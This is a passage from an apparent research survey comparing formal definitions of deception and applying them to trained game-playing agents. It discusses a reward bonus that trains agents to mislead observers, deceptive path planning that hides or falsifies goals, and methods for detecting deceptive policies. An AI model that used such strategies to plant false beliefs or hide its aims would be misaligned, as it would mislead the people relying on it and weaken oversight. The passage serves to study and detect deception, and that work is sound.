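- Kerr and Scharp (2020), in *The Information in Emotion Communication*, quote one from *Signals*, a book by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A signal is misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises that of a false one. It is deception if the sender does this systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.
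- Ștefan Sarkadi, in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020), defines deception as the intention to make a target believe something the deceiver thinks is false, in order to reach a further goal.
- Alon and colleagues require that the deceiver's policy earns it at least as much as any other, that for some part of the game the victim finds a false type at least as probable as the true one, and that the victim acts in the deceiver's favour. They measure the last of these by how far the victim's reward falls short of what it expected.
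- Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, say that one agent deceives another about a claim if it intends to bring about the other's decision, the other believes the claim, the claim is false, and the deceiver does not believe it.
- Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, say that a speaker deceives a listener who ends up with less reward than it would have got by acting on its prior beliefs.

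### What has to happen to the belief

For Skyrms, deception has to change the observer's probabilities, but it doesn't have to move them away from the truth overall. Suppose a blue player in Rescue the General is watching a red soldier, and initially believes the soldier is blue with probability 0.6, green with 0.2 and red with 0.2. The soldier then does something that no lumberjack would do, which rules out green and raises the other probabilities to 0.75 for blue and 0.25 for red. The observer now gives the true role a higher probability than before, and BBM's bonus is -0.22. But the probability of blue, a false role, has also risen, so by Skyrms's wording the action is misinformation. *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) objects that some of the signals Skyrms calls deceptive only leave the receiver less well informed than she could have been, and that objection fits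 this case.

Alon and colleagues' condition concerns only the observer's current belief, whatever it was before. A red soldier satisfies it before making a move, because blue already thinks that any stranger is three times as likely to be blue as red. A tie also satisfies it, although an observer evenly split between the truth and a falsehood is undecided rather than misled. They write that a deceptive policy knowingly installs a false belief, but none of the formal conditions tests what the deceiver knows or whether its policy caused the belief. Identifying deception therefore depends mostly on the other two conditions.

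Ward and colleagues define belief without using probabilities. In their definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim to be true and would have acted differently had it known the claim to be false. They illustrate this with a war game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target scores a point for attacking a weak signaller or for leaving a strong one alone. The signaller gets 2 points if it is not attacked, and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

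Both types defend, so the target learns nothing from the signal and correctly gives "strong" a probability of 0.9 both before and after it. BBM's bonus would be zero, and Skyrms would find no misinformation. But when the signaller is weak, the target acts as though it knew the signaller was strong, so Ward and colleagues count this as a false belief and the signaller as a deceiver. By the same definition, a blue soldier whose predictions change while its actions stay the same has not changed its beliefs. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all-or-nothing may be less precise than using a continuous measure.

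### Whether somebody has to lose

Skyrms and Alon et al. both require that the victim lose something. Sarkadi and Ward et al. don't, so they can count a white lie told for the listener's good as deception.

Abdulhai and colleagues define deception solely by the listener's loss of reward, but they leave open whether that reward measures how well the listener does at its task or how accurate its beliefs are. To find out which measure is closer to ordinary usage, they showed 50 people short exchanges between a house seller and a buyer, a nutritionist and a patient, and two colleagues making small talk. The participants rated how deceptive each exchange was from 1 to 5. The table gives the correlation between these ratings and each measure.

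| Exchange | Loss in the task | Loss of accuracy | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

People seem to care more about whether a listener ends up misinformed than about how much the listener is harmed. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that both matter because a combination of the two measures matches people's ratings best. But they fitted the combination to those ratings by regression, so it was bound to match them at least as well as either measure alone. The low correlations for nutrition advice and small talk also suggest that neither measure captures everything people mean by deception.

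### Six hard cases

Each of these cases meets some of the conditions and not others, or tests a condition that people might expect to matter:

1. Acting normally: a red soldier behaves exactly as a blue one would, and blue's belief that it is red stays at 0.2.
2. A misleading truth: after a killing in Storage, an impostor truthfully says that it saw Green there, knowing that Green left before the killing. The crew ejects Green.
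3. An equilibrium bluff: in the earlier poker game, the bettor bets on a losing hand and the caller folds.
4. An accident: a red soldier searching for the general passes among the trees. Blue takes it for the lumberjack, ignores it and loses.
5. A helpful falsehood: in Avalon, Merlin invents an argument for trusting a player he knows to be loyal. A teammate takes him for an ordinary member who reasons well, approves the team and wins.
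6. A failed attempt: a red soldier avoids the general to look innocent, but blue has learned to find this suspicious.

| Case | Skyrms | Sarkadi | Alon and colleagues | Ward and colleagues | Abdulhai and colleagues | BBM's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting normally | No | If red wants blue to think it is blue | If blue does worse than it expected | If red does it to make blue treat it as blue | No | Zero |
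| Misleading truth | If it is a regular tactic | Yes | If no other policy pays more | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Equilibrium bluff | Yes, if one counts the profit of the whole strategy | Yes | Not on average | Yes | Yes for the bluff, no for the strategy | Positive |
| Accident | Only if it becomes systematic | No | If no other policy pays more | No | Yes | Positive |
| Helpful falsehood | No | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the reward is accuracy | Positive |
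| Failed attempt | No | Yes, but unsuccessful | No | No | No | Negative, if red's estimates are right |

Misleading true statements cause the least disagreement because none of the definitions depends on whether a statement is true. Abdulhai and colleagues give several reasons for leaving truth out: no speaker can mention everything, true statements can mislead, and false statements can bring a listener with mistaken beliefs closer to the truth.

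Whether the bluff counts as deceptive depends on whether one judges a single hand or the whole strategy. A caller who learned nothing from the bet would still give the bettor a 0.5 chance of having a losing hand, and would always call. Against a bluff, always calling wins 200 chips, whereas the equilibrium strategy of calling half the time wins 100 on average, so the bluff costs the caller 100. Against a winning hand, calling half the time loses 50 chips on average instead of 100. Since two bets in three come from winning hands, the savings exactly cancel the costs. By Abdulhai and colleagues' measure, then, each bluff is deceptive but the betting strategy is neutral. Alon and colleagues' measure is also zero for the strategy, because the caller earns on average what it expected to earn.

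Sarkadi calls accidentally causing a false belief "unintended deception", although his definition of deception requires intention. He reports that very sceptical agents are prone to it in simulations, presumably because they also disbelieve things that are true. He defines deception as the intention itself, so an attempt that fools nobody still counts as deception, and it becomes successful once the deceiver achieves its goal.

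BBM's bonus is positive in four of the six cases, including the accident and the helpful falsehood. It doesn't measure intention or loss, and it may even be positive when an attempt fails but red wrongly thinks it worked.

### Hiding the truth and suggesting a falsehood

The military theorists Bell and Whaley divided deception into hiding the true and showing the false, as *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) explains. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, apply this distinction to an agent travelling to a destination that an observer is trying to guess. They look for paths that keep the observer from identifying the destination before the agent arrives, and rank them by how far along the last deceptive point lies.

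An example in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) shows both approaches. The agent starts in the bottom right corner and its true goal is in the top right, while a false goal moves down the left side. An agent that hides its goal stays equally far from the true and false goals for as long as it can. An agent that suggests the false goal follows it as it moves and turns back later.

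*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) gives a cost for an agent that wants to suggest a false goal:

cost = 1 + P(true goal) - P(most probable false goal)

The cost is 0 when the observer is certain of one false goal and 2 when it is certain of the true one. The table applies this formula to roles and compares it with BBM's bonus for a red soldier's first move.

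| New belief in red, green, blue | BBM's bonus | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 (no change) | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | +0.69 | 0.30 |
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | +0.69 | 0.40 |
| 0.1, 0.45, 0.45 | +0.69 | 0.65 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | -0.51 | 1.00 |

BBM rewards what *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) calls "diversionary" deception, where the observer is wrong in any way, rather than "targeted" deception, where the observer believes a particular falsehood that the deceiver chose. BBM's bonus depends only on the probability of the true role, so red earns the same bonus whether blue thinks it is a lumberjack, thinks it is a teammate or can't decide between the two.

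The bonus also rewards creating false beliefs more than hiding the truth. To earn a positive bonus, red has to shift some of blue's belief to another role. A red soldier that gives nothing away earns zero, and one that leaves blue completely undecided among the three roles loses 0.51, because blue started out thinking it was probably innocent. Leaving blue undecided earns a positive bonus only when blue already strongly suspects red. If blue were 90% sure of red's role, lowering that to one in three would earn 0.99.

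However, once blue knows red's current policy, red does best by acting like the average soldier. So if blue keeps track of red's policy as it changes, a reward for suggesting falsehoods becomes a reward for hiding.

### Intention in trained agents

Sarkadi objects that the programs behind fake news and deepfakes do not deceive anyone by themselves, because they cannot reason about what to tell whom. On this view they are tools, and the intention to deceive belongs to the people who use them. The objection has some force against BBM. Aitchison and colleagues wrote the reward for misleading, and before the finished soldier plays, they discard the module that estimates blue's beliefs.

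Ward and colleagues respond by defining intention in terms of behaviour, so they don't have to decide whether a program has a theory of mind. An agent intends to influence something if that was the reason for its decision, meaning it would have decided differently if the effect were already in place. In the war game, if the target never attacked, a weak signaller would retreat, because it would get 3 points for retreating and only 2 for defending. So when it defends, it must be doing so to prevent an attack.

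This definition excludes some innocent cases. If a submarine sends another an honest message about a minefield and noise garbles it, the sender has not deceived the receiver, because it did not intend the resulting false belief. A tennis umpire who wrongly calls a ball in does not deceive the players if he believes his own call.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, turned the definition into a program. It goes through every possible setting of a game, such as a strong or a weak signaller, and checks whether the definition's conditions hold in each. They used the program during training to reject deceptive policies, and the agent learned the best honest policy in both small games. An older method, which removes the agent's influence over the target's decision during training, also worked in the war game. It failed in the other game,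 where the agent has to help the target guess a number and can score only by influencing the target.

Their test compares the agent's policy with a reference policy, and the result can depend on which reference they choose. In the war game, the reference policy is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. Suppose the reference were always to retreat instead. Even if the target never attacked, always defending would earn 2.9 points on average over both types, while always retreating would earn only 2.1. The signaller would then have a reason to defend that had nothing to do with the target, and comparing these averages would show no intention to influence the target.

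It is also unclear what "would have decided differently" means for a neural network. After training, the network keeps playing the way it learned to, even if another way would now work better. Sahbane and colleagues treat an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Testing a trained network for this means retraining it under changed conditions. The test therefore shows what training rewards, but little about what happens inside the network during a game.

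Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions, which is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's result about goals. But researchers who control the game can also run experiments, and the green lumberjack in Rescue the General is a good candidate for one. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red learned to pass for green, that blue became hostile to soldiers who looked green, and that green then learned not to look green. If they are right, green should stop misleading blue when researchers retrain it in a version where blue cannot shoot it. If green's behaviour is only a side effect of how it looks for trees, the behaviour should stay the same.

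Others would drop the requirement of intention. Kerr and Scharp point out that this requirement rules out deception by animals that cannot form intentions, although deception seems to be common among animals. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, describes an imaginary predatory firefly with a mutation that makes it flash the mating signal of its prey. The first flash is an accident, but the mutant eats well and has offspring that flash the same way, so the misleading signal becomes systematic and benefits the sender, as Skyrms requires. Reinforcement learning can similarly turn an accident into a habit. On this view, an agent can deceive without having anything like a purpose, as long as the behaviour persists because it misleads.

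The choice between these approaches matters for BBM. Suppose researchers fixed blue's decisions but let its predictions vary. A red soldier that misleads blue only for the bonus would keep doing so, since the bonus depends on those predictions. By Ward and colleagues' test, the soldier never intended to influence blue's decisions, so it is not a deceiver. An agent that had learned to mislead purely to win, as a D-BOS Spy might, would have no reason to continue and would count as a deceiver.
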